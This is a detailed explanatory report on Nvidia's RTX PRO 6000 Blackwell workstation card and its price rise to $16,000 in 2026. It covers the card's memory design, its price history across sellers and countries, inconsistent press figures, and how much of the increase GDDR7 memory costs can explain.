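# Nvidia's price increase for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell to $16,000

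## The card, its memory and the ways it is sold

The Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell is a graphics card for professional desktop computers. It has 96GB of memory, and many buyers use it to run AI models on their own machines. Retailers took pre-orders in spring 2025, starting at $7,673. TweakTown reported in *NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU price almost doubles, reaching $16,000* (2026) that Nvidia raised the price in its online store to $16,000 in August 2026, up from $13,250 in June. The card still cost $16,000 in late September, when Parvez wrote in *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers* (2026) that Nvidia is not aiming the card at gamers.

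### The chip, the memory and the three editions

A graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a computer and has a graphics processor (GPU) and its own memory (VRAM). Drawing an image means doing a very large number of small, similar calculations at once. Running an AI model involves much the same kind of work, which is why graphics cards are in such demand for AI.

Workstation cards are graphics cards made for professional use. Engineers use them for computer-aided design, architects and film studios for rendering, and scientists for simulation. DEVELOP3D tested the new range on design, visualisation and AI work in its review, *RTX Pro Blackwell*. Workstation cards generally have more memory than gaming cards. PNY's specification sheet for the card, *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition*, also advertises business-grade drivers and certification by professional software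 makers.

The RTX PRO 6000 uses the GB202, the most powerful chip in Nvidia's Blackwell graphics family. The GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, and the RTX PRO 5500, another workstation card, use the same chip. The RTX PRO 5500 was listed at $17,999 in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. A complete GB202 has 192 blocks of 128 cores, the small units that do arithmetic, according to an Nvidia technical whitepaper. The RTX PRO 6000 has 188 working blocks, or 24,064 cores. (The whitepaper's text calls this the full chip, but its tables give the lower figure.) The RTX 5090 has 170 blocks and 21,760 cores, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU with 96GB GDDR7 costs $8435* (2025), so the RTX PRO 6000 has about 11% more.

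The difference in memory is much larger. Nvidia's product page lists 96GB of error-correcting GDDR7 for the RTX PRO 6000, with a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s and a maximum power draw of 600W for the card. The RTX 5090 has the same bandwidth and draws nearly as much power, 575W, but has only 32GB. Error correction can repair a stray flipped bit, which is useful in a calculation that runs for days. The gaming cards also have single-bit correction, which is built into GDDR7 chips and always on, according to Nvidia's whitepaper.

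Nvidia reached 96GB by using bigger memory modules and twice as many of them. GB202 has sixteen memory controllers, each with a 32-bit connection. On the RTX 5090 each controller serves one 2GB module, which makes 32GB. The RTX PRO 6000 uses 3GB modules and carries them on both sides of the board, an arrangement that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU is listed for $8,565*, from March 2025, describes as "clam-shell mode". Each controller then serves two modules:

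16 controllers × 2 modules × 3GB = 96GB

The two modules in a pair share one connection, so the second adds capacity but no bandwidth. Both cards therefore have the same bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s (512 bits × 28 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte). The RTX PRO 6000 uses 32 modules, so any increase in the price of one module is multiplied by 32, as TweakTown noted in August.

The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7, the current generation of graphics memory, which comes as separate chips on the circuit board around the processor. It has no HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which is faster, more expensive and used mainly in data-center AI chips. Manufacturers stack HBM dies and place the stack right beside the processor, with a far wider connection between the two. Nvidia's product page uses the words "high-bandwidth memory" in a passage about dividing one card into as many as four isolated parts, but the phrase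 refers to the card's GDDR7.

Nvidia makes the RTX PRO 6000 in three editions, all with the same chip, core count and amount of memory. "RTX PRO 6000" alone normally means the Workstation Edition. The figures below come from Nvidia's comparison of the series and its datasheets for the Max-Q and Server editions, except the eight-card limit, which comes from the launch announcement.

| | Workstation Edition | Max-Q Workstation Edition | Server Edition |
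|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96GB GDDR7 | 96GB GDDR7 | 96GB GDDR7 |
| Bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,597 GB/s |
| Power | 600W | 300W | 400–600W |
| Cooling | Fans that blow air through the card | Blower fan | No fan |
| Intended use | One card in a desktop | Up to four cards in a workstation | Up to eight cards in a server |

The Max-Q runs at a lower clock speed. By Nvidia's figures, it keeps 88% of the Workstation Edition's peak AI performance at half the power, so four Max-Qs could draw 1,200W, compared with 2,400W for four Workstation Editions. The system builder Puget Systems, in *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q Workstation Edition 96GB*, recommends the Max-Q for machines with several cards and the Workstation Edition for anyone who wants a single card. The Server Edition depends entirely on the server's fans for cooling. Nvidia disables its four display sockets at the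 factory, according to Puget Systems' *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition 96GB*.

Nvidia charged $13,250 for both the Workstation and Max-Q editions in June 2026, although the Max-Q is slower. Their lowest pre-order prices in 2025 were also the same. This would make sense if the price depends more on the chip and memory, which are identical in both cards, than on speed.

### Why 96GB matters

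An AI language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training has set. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and it goes fastest when all the parameters sit in VRAM. A rough formula gives the space they need:

memory in GB ≈ parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

Most developers publish their models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140GB of memory, more than any single card discussed so far has. Users can shrink the model by rounding each parameter to fewer bits, which is known as quantization. The same model needs about 70GB at 8 bits and about 35GB at 4 bits. It also needs working memory, mainly to store intermediate results for the text it has processed so far. This grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users.

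At 8 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model therefore fits on an RTX PRO 6000 with about 26GB to spare. It does not fit in the 32GB of an RTX 5090 even at 4 bits, because the parameters alone exceed that card's memory by about 3GB. By the same formula, the largest model that fits at 8 bits has under 96 billion parameters on the RTX PRO 6000 and under 32 billion on the RTX 5090.

Blackwell cards have circuits for a 4-bit format, FP4. Nvidia says in the whitepaper that good quantization methods give "virtually no loss in quality", but this is the manufacturer's own claim, and the loss will vary with the model and the task. In Nvidia's example, an RTX PRO 6000 took just over 7 seconds to generate an image with the FLUX.dev model at 16 bits and 3.3 seconds at 4 bits. Smaller formats also help owners of smaller cards, but they let 96GB hold larger models too, so they don't obviously make the larger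 card less attractive.

A user whose model doesn't fit in a card's VRAM can leave part of it in the computer's main memory, which the GPU reaches over a much slower link, or split it across several cards. Three RTX 5090s have 96GB in total, but together they can draw 1,725W, and the software has to divide the model and pass data between cards.

Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on the card, and bandwidth strongly affects how fast it runs. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the card has to read all of a conventional model's parameters. At 1,792 GB/s it can read 70GB about 25 times a second, so one user of the 8-bit model would get at most about 25 tokens a second without further optimizations. The RTX 5090's memory is just as fast but too small to hold the model.

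Nvidia's page for the Max-Q edition promotes running language models and AI agents "locally and securely", with up to 384GB across four cards, and presents the memory as a way to avoid "costly cloud resources". In the March 2025 launch announcement (Nvidia, 2025), Shaun Greene of the software company SoftServe credited the 96GB of memory and the card's processing power with making his firm up to three times as productive with models including Llama 3.3-70B, which is the size worked out above. He added that workstations could now handle jobs that had previously required the cloud or rack servers. A testimonial in a press release is weak evidence for the threefold gain, but his claim about where the work can run is more believable because it follows from the arithmetic above.

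### Sales channels and kinds of price

Nvidia sells the card directly through its online marketplace and also supplies it to other companies. The board partner mentioned most often is PNY, which sells Nvidia's professional cards under its own brand. TechRadar's *Nvidia's most expensive Blackwell card gets massive price cut*, from March 2025, also names Leadtek and Elsa. Nvidia said in its launch announcement that distributors such as PNY and TD SYNNEX would have the two workstation editions from April 2025, and that computer makers including BOXX, Dell, HP, Lambda and Lenovo would follow in May. Further down the supply chain are general retailers such as Newegg and B&H, and resellers such as Connection that deal mostly with businesses.

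These routes overlap. Nvidia's marketplace carries PNY's version of the card as well as its own, and in June 2026 it listed the PNY card at $11,359.99, 14% less than Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250*. Some of the offers on Newegg came from third-party sellers, and others were OEM units, which manufacturers intend for system builders and sell in bulk without retail packaging. Bulk cards were slightly cheaper from the beginning, with Connection asking $8,435 for one in 2025 and $8,565 for a boxed card.

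Nvidia announced the Server Edition for complete servers from Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro, and for rental through cloud companies such as Amazon's AWS and CoreWeave. By June 2026 Newegg was also selling the card separately, at $14,999, although TechRadar had expected that nobody would.

With this many sellers, the card has several prices on any given day. The list price is what Nvidia shows for its own card on its own marketplace, which was $16,000 in August 2026. A street price is what a retailer or reseller asks, and it can be above or below the list price. In June 2026, when the list price was $13,250, Newegg asked $12,099.99 for the Workstation Edition and B&H asked $13,349. A pre-order price is what a seller asked in 2025 before it had cards to ship. The lowest, $7,673, came from two business suppliers, Tech-America and Directdial. TechRadar suspected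 that both drew on the same database, in which case their listings count as only one piece of evidence about the early price.

Press reports often use another term, MSRP (manufacturer's suggested retail price), which is misleading for this card. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Is Now Over 50% More*, on the hardware site Wccftech, reports that Nvidia never gave an official MSRP for the RTX PRO 6000. Nvidia's launch announcement contains no price, and the specification table in CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils Blackwell RTX PRO GPUs with up to 96GB VRAM* lists the launch MSRP as "TBC", next to $6,799 for the previous model, the 48GB RTX 6000 Ada.

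The figure usually used in place of an MSRP, $8,565, came from the reseller Connection, which put up product pages in March 2025, before it had the card on sale. Tom's Hardware warned at the time that the listings were premature and that shelf prices might well differ. Later reports left out the warning. In June 2026 Tom's Hardware itself gave $8,565 as the launch price and called it the MSRP in a headline, then used "MSRP" in the article for Nvidia's new price of $13,250. In coverage of this card, the term can therefore mean either a reseller's early listing or Nvidia's list price at the time of writing.

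The size of the increase depends on the starting price. TweakTown compared $16,000 with $8,565 and reported a rise of 87%. TechSpot (2026) started from the pre-order price of roughly $7,600 and reported 110%. Both calculations are correct, but each compares Nvidia's list price with a reseller's asking price from more than a year earlier. Nvidia's list price rose 21% between June and August 2026.

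## Price listings from March 2025 to December 2026

Nvidia's own store listed the RTX PRO 6000 at $8,900 in May 2026, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA’s Fastest PRO GPU Is Silently Breaching The $10,000 US Price Barrier*. By mid-June, at most six weeks later, the price there had risen 49% to $13,250. The August increase to $16,000 was smaller, at 21%, and came within the following two months.

For about a year before May, most US sellers asked between $8,000 and $11,000, with no steady upward trend. One of the lowest prices came eight months after the launch, when Newegg cut the card to $7,999 in a Black Friday sale in November 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's monster RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPU with 96GB GDDR7*.

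The table gives US prices for the Workstation Edition, before sales tax. The 2025 figures come from Tom's Hardware, TechRadar and TweakTown. The May figures come from Mujtaba, the June figures from Tom's Hardware, the August price from TweakTown and the September price from Parvez.

| Date | Seller | Price | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Connection | $8,565 boxed, $8,435 bulk | Reseller's early listing, no stock |
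| March 2025 | Tech-America, Directdial | $7,673 | Pre-order |
| November 2025 | Newegg | $7,999, cut from $9,299 | Street price, sale |
| May 2026 | Nvidia | $8,900 | List price, out of stock |
| May 2026 | Newegg | $9,349 | Street price |
| May 2026 | Amazon | $9,449 | Street price |
| May 2026 | Micro Center | $9,999 | Street price |
| May 2026 | B&H | $11,500 | Street price |
| June 2026 | Nvidia | $13,250 | List price |
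| June 2026 | Newegg | $12,099.99 | Street price |
| June 2026 | B&H | $13,349 | Street price |
| August 2026 | Nvidia | $16,000 | List price |
| 26 September 2026 | Not specified | $16,000 | Press report |

### The first listings

Connection listed the card within days of Nvidia unveiling it at its GTC conference in March 2025. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Cards With 96GB Of GDDR7 Listed* gives Connection's prices as $8,565.18 for a boxed Workstation Edition, $8,561.18 for a boxed Max-Q and $8,435.44 for either one in bulk packaging.

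The hardware site VideoCardz reported the pages over a weekend. Connection had taken down the pages for both editions by the time T0@st wrote about them a few days later in *Japanese Retailer Reportedly Prepping NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 96 GB Stock*.

TechRadar reported the $7,673 pre-orders in the week after the conference, soon after reporters learned of Connection's $8,435 price. It described the pre-orders as 9% cheaper than Connection's price and said Connection's pages were gone "for now".

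TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000*, from August 2026, reverses this order, with pre-orders at just over $7,600 in early 2025 and a listing at around $8,500 "the following month". The two prices can't have been a month apart, since both were in the press within about a week of the announcement. TechSpot's order could still be right, because Tech-America and Directdial may have put up their pages before any journalist noticed them, and T0@st mentions buyers who had already pre-ordered by the time of the VideoCardz report, without saying what they paid. In TechSpot's version, the price was already climbing in spring 2025, whereas reports from the time show different sellers asking different prices for a card that none of them had.

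The 9% gap is a fair comparison because $7,673 was also the price without retail packaging. TechRadar noted that boxed cards cost slightly more. Connection's boxed price of $8,565 is a less direct comparison, though packaging accounts for only about $130 of the difference between it and $7,673.

By the standards of the previous model, these early prices were not especially high. Connection's $8,565 was 26% more than the launch price of the RTX 6000 Ada, for twice the memory. At the pre-order price the gap was smaller still: TechRadar put it at about $1,100 over what the older card cost at the time. Dividing the price by the memory shows how far the card's position has changed since:

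| Card and price | Price per GB of memory |
|---|---|
| RTX 6000 Ada at launch, $6,799 | $142 |
| RTX PRO 6000, March 2025, $8,565 | $89 |
| RTX PRO 6000, June 2026, $13,250 | $138 |
| RTX PRO 6000, August 2026, $16,000 | $167 |

In 2025, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cost 37% less per gigabyte of memory than its predecessor, the Ada, did at launch. By August 2026, Nvidia's list price for the Blackwell card was 18% higher per gigabyte than the Ada's launch price, and 2.4 times as high for the whole card.

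### Street prices from launch to May 2026

Once the card was on sale, US shops mostly asked more than Connection had. In its Black Friday report, TweakTown put the range since launch at $8,500 to $11,000, with an average of around $9,000. Newegg cut its price from $9,299 to $7,999 for the sale, 7% below the $8,565 that later reports treated as the launch MSRP. TweakTown noted that the price of ordinary computer memory was already soaring at the time.

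Two Newegg pages from March 2026 or earlier show the price back above $9,000. One listed an Nvidia card in OEM packaging for $9,049.99, reduced from $9,899.99. The other, *PNY NVIDIA RTX PRO™ 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition*, listed the boxed PNY version at $9,999, but it was out of stock. Both offers included a free server motherboard, so the card effectively cost somewhat less than the listed price for buyers who could use the motherboard.

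The same complication affects the May prices. Newegg's $9,349 included a mini PC that Mujtaba valued at almost $700, and Micro Center's $9,999 was after a $1,000 discount. B&H charged $11,500, 23% more than Newegg. Nvidia's $8,900 was the lowest of the five prices, but it was the only one at which the Workstation Edition was unavailable. Nvidia had only the Max-Q left.

This makes the 49% jump in Nvidia's list price between May and June look more dramatic than it was for buyers. Newegg's price rose 29%, from $9,349 to $12,099.99, and B&H's rose 16%, from $11,500 to $13,349. Nvidia's price was below that of all four retailers in May and above Newegg's by June, so at least part of the jump was Nvidia catching up with what shops already charged. The retail figures are a little rough, since the offers in the two months may have differed in packaging, extras or seller. The free mini PC doesn't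 fully explain the gap between Nvidia's 49% and Newegg's 29%, because subtracting its full $700 from Newegg's May price only brings Newegg's rise to about 40%.

### How far sellers differed in June

Tom's Hardware compared prices at three shops in mid-June 2026, shortly after Nvidia changed its price to $13,250. The percentages show how each shop's price differed from the price of the same card on Nvidia's marketplace.

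| Card | Nvidia marketplace | Newegg | B&H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Workstation Edition | $13,250 | $12,099.99 (−9%) | $13,349 (+1%) |
| Nvidia, Max-Q | $13,250 | $14,999 (+13%) | $13,999 (+6%) |
| PNY, Workstation Edition | $11,359.99 | $13,645 (+20%) | $14,499 (+28%) |
| PNY, Max-Q | Not listed | Not listed | $13,999 |
| Server Edition | Not listed | $14,999 | Not listed |

Only one of the six retail prices that can be compared was lower than Nvidia's. The widest gap was for the PNY card, which B&H sold for $3,139 more than Nvidia's marketplace did. A buyer's choice of shop in June could therefore affect the price more than Nvidia's $2,750 list price increase did in August.

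Newegg charged $2,899 more for the Max-Q than for the Workstation Edition, even though the Max-Q is slower. Newegg's mix of third-party and OEM offers probably explains part of the variation in prices. Tom's Hardware advised readers to shop around before buying, and these figures support that advice.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison in August. The reports of the $16,000 price give only Nvidia's figure, so it isn't clear how much US retailers raised their own prices.

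### Asking prices and actual sales

All of these figures are asking prices. They show what a seller wanted on a given day and, where the same seller appears more than once, which way its price moved, but not whether anyone paid it. Nvidia listed the card at $8,900 in May but was out of stock. In August, the card also could not be ordered from Nvidia's marketplace at the new price, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell подорожала до $16 000*, published on the Russian site iXBT.

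Some buyers don't pay the listed price. Companies that order many cards or whole workstations usually negotiate prices that don't appear on product pages. *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Appears On Multiple Retailers*, Khan's 2025 report on overseas prices, also mentions a Reddit user who had posted pictures of the card after receiving a $5,000 grant from Nvidia.

Listings also don't show how many cards were sold. Newegg's page for the OEM card had a best-seller badge for "AI Accelerator Cards", but that only ranks it within one shop's category and could mean ten cards a week or a thousand. A higher price could mean that a seller's costs have gone up or that it has more customers than cards.

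Price records for gaming cards are much better than those for the RTX PRO 6000. For TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), Tim Schiesser gathered prices in ten countries, took the lowest in each and checked that the card was available at that price. Even with this method, prices from a single country can be misleading. The cheapest RTX 5050, an entry-level card, rose from $310 to $420 in the US in one month but only slightly in most of the other countries. The RTX PRO 6000 prices come from scattered reports by different reporters, nearly all in the US, so small changes mean little. The rise from around $9,000 to $16,000 is too large to be explained by reporters checking different shops.

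### August 2026 and the latest known price

Nvidia raised the price to $16,000 between 13 June, when Tom's Hardware published the older price, and 13 August, when TechSpot published the new one. Darth Sahara wrote on 17 August that the change had come within "a few weeks". He also calculated that companies that build workstations would pay $32,000 for the graphics cards in a two-card machine and $64,000 for those in a four-card one. Four cards would have cost $53,000 at the June price.

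The latest dated price is $16,000, which Parvez gave on 26 September 2026. Searches found no listings from October, November or early December, so the price at the end of 2026 is unknown.

The price of the RTX PRO 6000 may well be higher. TechSpot found at the start of November that gaming cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. In mid-October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU prices spike in Japan* reported that third-party sellers were asking almost $10,000 for an RTX 5090, compared with a little over $4,000 in June. The lower-numbered RTX PRO 5500 was already at $17,999 in November. These prices are for other cards, but it would be surprising if the RTX PRO 6000 had become cheaper while other graphics cards became more expensive.

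### Prices in Europe and Japan

In spring 2025, US sellers were asking around $8,500 for the card, while prices in headlines about other countries were above $10,000 or even $11,000. Most of the difference was tax, because European shops normally include value-added tax (VAT) in their listed prices, whereas US shops add sales tax at checkout.

The last column of the next table removes tax from the prices, assuming VAT of 20% in the UK and 19% in the EU, and consumption tax of 10% in Japan. The local prices and dollar conversions come from Khan, except those for Scan and Japan, which come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU with 96GB GDDR7 listed*.

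| Seller, spring 2025 | Local price | In dollars | In dollars without tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda-Tek, UK | £7,659.18 | $10,166 | $8,472 |
| Scan, UK (PNY card) | £7,859.99 | $10,433 | $8,694 |
| EU retailer, lowest price | €8,982 | $10,190 | $8,563 |
| EU retailer, higher price | €10,922 | $12,391 | $10,413 |
| Japanese retailer | ¥1,630,600 | $11,326 | $10,296 |

Without tax, the cheapest British and European offers are within about 1% of Connection's boxed price. Khan stated that the Lambda-Tek price and the lower EU price included VAT. The other three prices are assumed to include it, which is likely for shops that sell to the public. Khan didn't name the EU countries, and VAT rates in the EU run from 17% to 27%, so the pre-tax figure of $8,563 could be anywhere from about $8,020 to $8,710.

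In Japan, by contrast, the card cost about 20% more than at Connection, even if the listed price included consumption tax. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single listing that appeared before the card's planned Japanese release in May 2025. But there was a similar gap for gaming cards later. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware compared a photograph of prices in a Japanese shop with Amazon's US prices and found that the Japanese prices were 6% to 41% higher.

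The dollar value of a foreign price also changes with the exchange rate, even if the shop's price stays the same. TweakTown's conversion of a yen price to $11,326 implies a rate of about 144 yen to the dollar. At 160 yen, the same price would have been about $10,190.

The one useful European price for the later period comes from the German reseller Serverschmiede. Its undated page, *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell 96GB GDDR7*, appears to be from 2026 and offers the card for €16,921 with VAT, or €14,219.33 without, with delivery in one to two days. The price without VAT equals Nvidia's $16,000 when a euro is worth $1.125, and exceeds it when the euro is stronger.

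Serverschmiede's price of €16,921 is 88% higher than the lowest EU price in 2025, €8,982. Both prices include VAT, and comparing them in euros avoids the currency problem. The increase is very close to the 87% between Connection's listing and Nvidia's August price, but the match is partly luck because the two euro prices come from different sellers, which may be in different countries. It is still the best sign that prices near the new level were not confined to Nvidia's own store. Serverschmiede also had cards to ship, unlike Nvidia's marketplace in August.

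### Choosing a baseline

Published figures for the increase range from 21% to 110%, depending on the baseline.

| Starting price | Rise to $13,250 (June) | Rise to $16,000 (August) |
|---|---|---|
| $7,673, lowest pre-order, March 2025 | 73% | 109% |
| $7,999, Newegg sale, November 2025 | 66% | 100% |
| $8,565, Connection, March 2025 | 55% | 87% |
| $8,900, Nvidia's list price, May 2026 | 49% | 80% |
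| $13,250, Nvidia's list price, June 2026 | – | 21% |

The $8,900 baseline is the best of these for describing what Nvidia did, since both prices are for the same card at the same shop, but it goes back only to May 2026. Connection's $8,565 is a reasonable baseline for a comparison with 2025, though it was at the low end of what shops went on to charge. The rise from TweakTown's 2025 average of about $9,000 to $16,000 is 78%. A fair single figure for the increase is about 80%.

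"Doubled" is harder to defend, because it is true only of the two cheapest offers of 2025, the pre-order price and, to within two dollars, the Black Friday price. Few buyers can have paid either. Дорошенко used the word in the headline of *Nvidia подвоїла ціну на RTX PRO 6000* ("Nvidia has doubled the price", 2026) on the Ukrainian site Gagadget, and the site's English, German, French, Spanish and Russian versions did the same. In the known listings, Nvidia itself never sold the card for $8,000, so TweakTown's "almost double" is closer.

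Some published percentages are wrong for any known launch price. TechSpot wrote that by June the price had risen 80% over the launch price, to "more than $13,000". TechSpot gave starting prices of $7,600 and $8,500, and a rise to $13,250 is 74% from the first and 56% from the second. A rise of 80% would need a launch price of about $7,360, and no known seller listed the card that low. TechSpot also wrote in the same article that the RTX 5090 launched "earlier this year", although it was already on sale in March 2025, so the article's dates and percentages both need checking against other reports.

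Other reports contain smaller errors. TweakTown's Black Friday headline read "down from $10K", but the article gives the earlier price as $9,299. In June, Mujtaba wrote in *NVIDIA’s 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell* that the price of $13,250 was over 60% above a launch price of "around $8000" and over 30% above the previous month's price. The 30% figure is consistent with the $10,000 mark in the headline of his May report, but that report also gave a price of $8,900 at Nvidia's own store, from which the increase was 49%.

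Gizchina's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250* (2026) gets its price comparisons right, at 55% and 73%, but its summary misleadingly attributes only 8% of the rise to manufacturing costs, "per Tom's Hardware". Tom's Hardware did not report this. The figure matches an unsourced reader comment under the article, which claimed that the card had become about 8% more expensive to make and that supply and demand therefore accounted for the other 92% of the increase. That conclusion doesn't follow even if the 8% is right. If the card cost $4,000 to make, for example, an 8% rise would add $320, or about 7% of the $4,685 difference between Connection's price and $13,250. If it cost $2,000, the share would be half that. Calculating the real share requires an estimate of the card's manufacturing cost, especially the cost of its 96GB of memory.

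## Memory prices and the cost of making the card

The memory shortage explains part of the card's price increase to $16,000. Going by the best module prices available, the memory on one card cost about $290 in 2025 and between $1,900 and $2,200 in July 2026. The card's price rose by $7,435, roughly four times the increase in its memory cost. Most reports blame the shortage for the $16,000 price. TweakTown named memory as the main reason in August, but said this was an assumption.

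### How AI data centers made graphics memory expensive

DRAM chips hold the data a computer is working on. Their varieties include DDR5 for PCs and servers, GDDR for graphics cards, and HBM. The three big manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, can switch production capacity from one variety to another.

AI data centers need HBM for their AI chips and DDR5 for the servers around them. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that tracks memory prices, expected the largest cloud companies to increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), memory and storage chips make up 47% of that spending in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027, though part of the growth comes from higher prices.

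The manufacturers gave these customers priority. In late 2025 TechSpot wrote that manufacturers were moving capacity to HBM and making less DDR and GDDR, and that SK Hynix had already sold all its memory output for 2026. DDR5 soon became more attractive to make as well. HBM3e, a recent version of HBM, used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, but TrendForce (2025) expected the gap to narrow to one to two times by the end of 2026. Some suppliers were therefore moving capacity back to DDR5, which did not increase the supply of GDDR7.

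Long-term contracts made the shortage worse for buyers without them. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) describes how all three manufacturers moved to larger and longer agreements with fewer customers. It also reports that the average price of a 32GB DDR5 kit for PCs had risen 363% in a year.

By April 2026, memory manufacturers were giving GDDR6 and GDDR7 only "limited capacity", according to TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*. Demand for graphics memory was weak by the summer. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, a TrendForce report from 3 July 2026, attributes this partly to poor laptop sales and partly to the RTX PRO 6000, which had not brought the expected surge in GDDR7 orders. Prices still rose because suppliers kept moving capacity to other products.

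The remark about the RTX PRO 6000 counts somewhat against the view that unexpectedly strong sales of the card drove up its price. It may mean that fewer people wanted the card than memory makers had hoped, or that Nvidia had too few GB202 chips to use more memory.

Most large buyers pay contract prices, which they usually negotiate with manufacturers each quarter. Spot prices are for immediate purchases on the open market. The table shows TrendForce's forecasts for contract prices of conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM. The forecasts come from TrendForce (2026) for the first quarter, DRAMeXchange for the second and third, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) for the fourth. The last column compounds the quarterly forecasts.

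| Quarter of 2026 | Forecast rise over the previous quarter | Price relative to the fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90–95% | 1.9–2.0 times |
| Second | 58–63% | 3.0–3.2 times |
| Third | 13–18% | 3.4–3.8 times |
| Fourth | 10–15% | 3.7–4.3 times |

These are forecasts, but sales figures suggest a rise of similar size. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports a finding by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. This implies that the average price was about 4.5 times as high as the year before. The average includes HBM, so a change in product mix may account for some of the increase.

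### What a GDDR7 module costs

TrendForce's public reports give percentage changes in graphics memory prices but no dollar price for GDDR7. The dollar figures in circulation come from unnamed industry sources who spoke to hardware sites.

The best estimate for the price of GDDR7 in 2025 is about $3 per gigabyte, or about $6 for a 2GB module and $9 for a 3GB module. TechSpot based the estimate on conversations with graphics card makers and on market data for the previous generation, GDDR6, which cost around $2.50 per gigabyte. GDDR7 was harder to price because Nvidia was practically its only buyer.

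In July 2026 a 2GB module cost roughly $20 and a 3GB module $60 to $70, according to TrendForce News' *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super Refresh Faces Launch Uncertainty* (2026).

| GDDR7 module | 2025 | July 2026 | July price relative to 2025 | July price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2GB | about $6 | about $20 | 3.3 times | $10 |
| 3GB | about $9 | $60–70 | 6.7–7.8 times | $20–23 |

The July figures are less authoritative than they look because TrendForce's news desk, which is separate from its researchers, took them from the hardware site VideoCardz, which cited unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*, based on the same VideoCardz report, puts 3GB modules at two to three times the price of 2GB ones. By that estimate, the price of a 3GB module could be as low as $40.

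The 2GB price is credible because its 3.3-fold increase is close to the forecast for conventional DRAM as a whole. The price of GDDR6 also tripled, from $2.80 to $8.40 per gigabyte, between late October 2025 and September 2026, according to TrendForce News' *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 Could Boost Graphics DRAM Demand* (2026).

The price of 3GB modules rose far more than the general market did, and none of these reports explains why. Nvidia reportedly told a board partner to hold back the RTX 50 Super, a planned series of gaming cards with 3GB modules, because of the modules' cost. This supports the reported price rise, but it also comes from VideoCardz. If 3GB modules really are that expensive, the RTX PRO 6000 is badly affected, because it would have only 64GB of memory with 2GB modules in all 32 positions.

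Mujtaba (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* that the cost of GDDR6 and GDDR7 had risen tenfold. He gave no source or starting date, and the other figures for GDDR6 contradict his claim. A tenfold rise would put a 3GB module at $90, which is still useful as an upper limit.

### How much of the increase memory can explain

The card's price rose by $7,435, from $8,565 to $16,000, which is $232 for each of its 32 memory modules. Memory alone would account for the increase only if a module that cost $9 in 2025 now cost $241, but the highest reported price is $70.

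Pass-through, the part of the increase that covers higher costs, can be estimated from the module prices under these assumptions:

- Connection's early listing of $8,565 represents the 2025 price of the card.
- A 3GB module cost $9 when Nvidia made the first cards.
- Nvidia paid the July market price for the memory on the cards it offered in August.
- The GPU, circuit board, cooler and assembly cost the same as before.
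- Nvidia sells directly at $16,000, so no reseller takes a share.

The last column of the table adds an allowance for Nvidia's profit margin, which is explained below.

| Price of a 3GB module in 2026 | Extra memory cost per card | Share of the $7,435 | Share if Nvidia also keeps a 60% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30, same price per GB as a 2GB module | $672 | 9% | 23% |
| $40, twice the price of a 2GB module | $992 | 13% | 33% |
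| $60, low end of the July report | $1,632 | 22% | 55% |
| $70, high end of the July report | $1,952 | 26% | 66% |
| $90, tenfold rise | $2,592 | 35% | 87% |

Higher memory costs therefore probably account for between 13% and 26% of the price increase, and the upper part of that range has more support. Even the tenfold rise in memory prices would account for only about a third.

Some of the assumptions could easily be wrong. Nvidia is a huge customer and may pay less than the board partners who presumably talked to VideoCardz, which would make the pass-through smaller. But Mujtaba reports that other graphics card components have also become more expensive, and each extra $100 of such costs would add 1.3 percentage points to the pass-through.

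Reseller margins make little difference to memory's share of the price increase. If Connection kept 10% of its $8,565, its supplier received about $7,700. The supplier's price then rose by about $8,300, and the extra memory cost at July's module prices accounts for 20% to 24% of that. If a reseller takes 10% of the new price, covering the extra memory cost adds $1,813 to $2,169 to what the buyer pays, or 24% to 29% of the buyer's increase.

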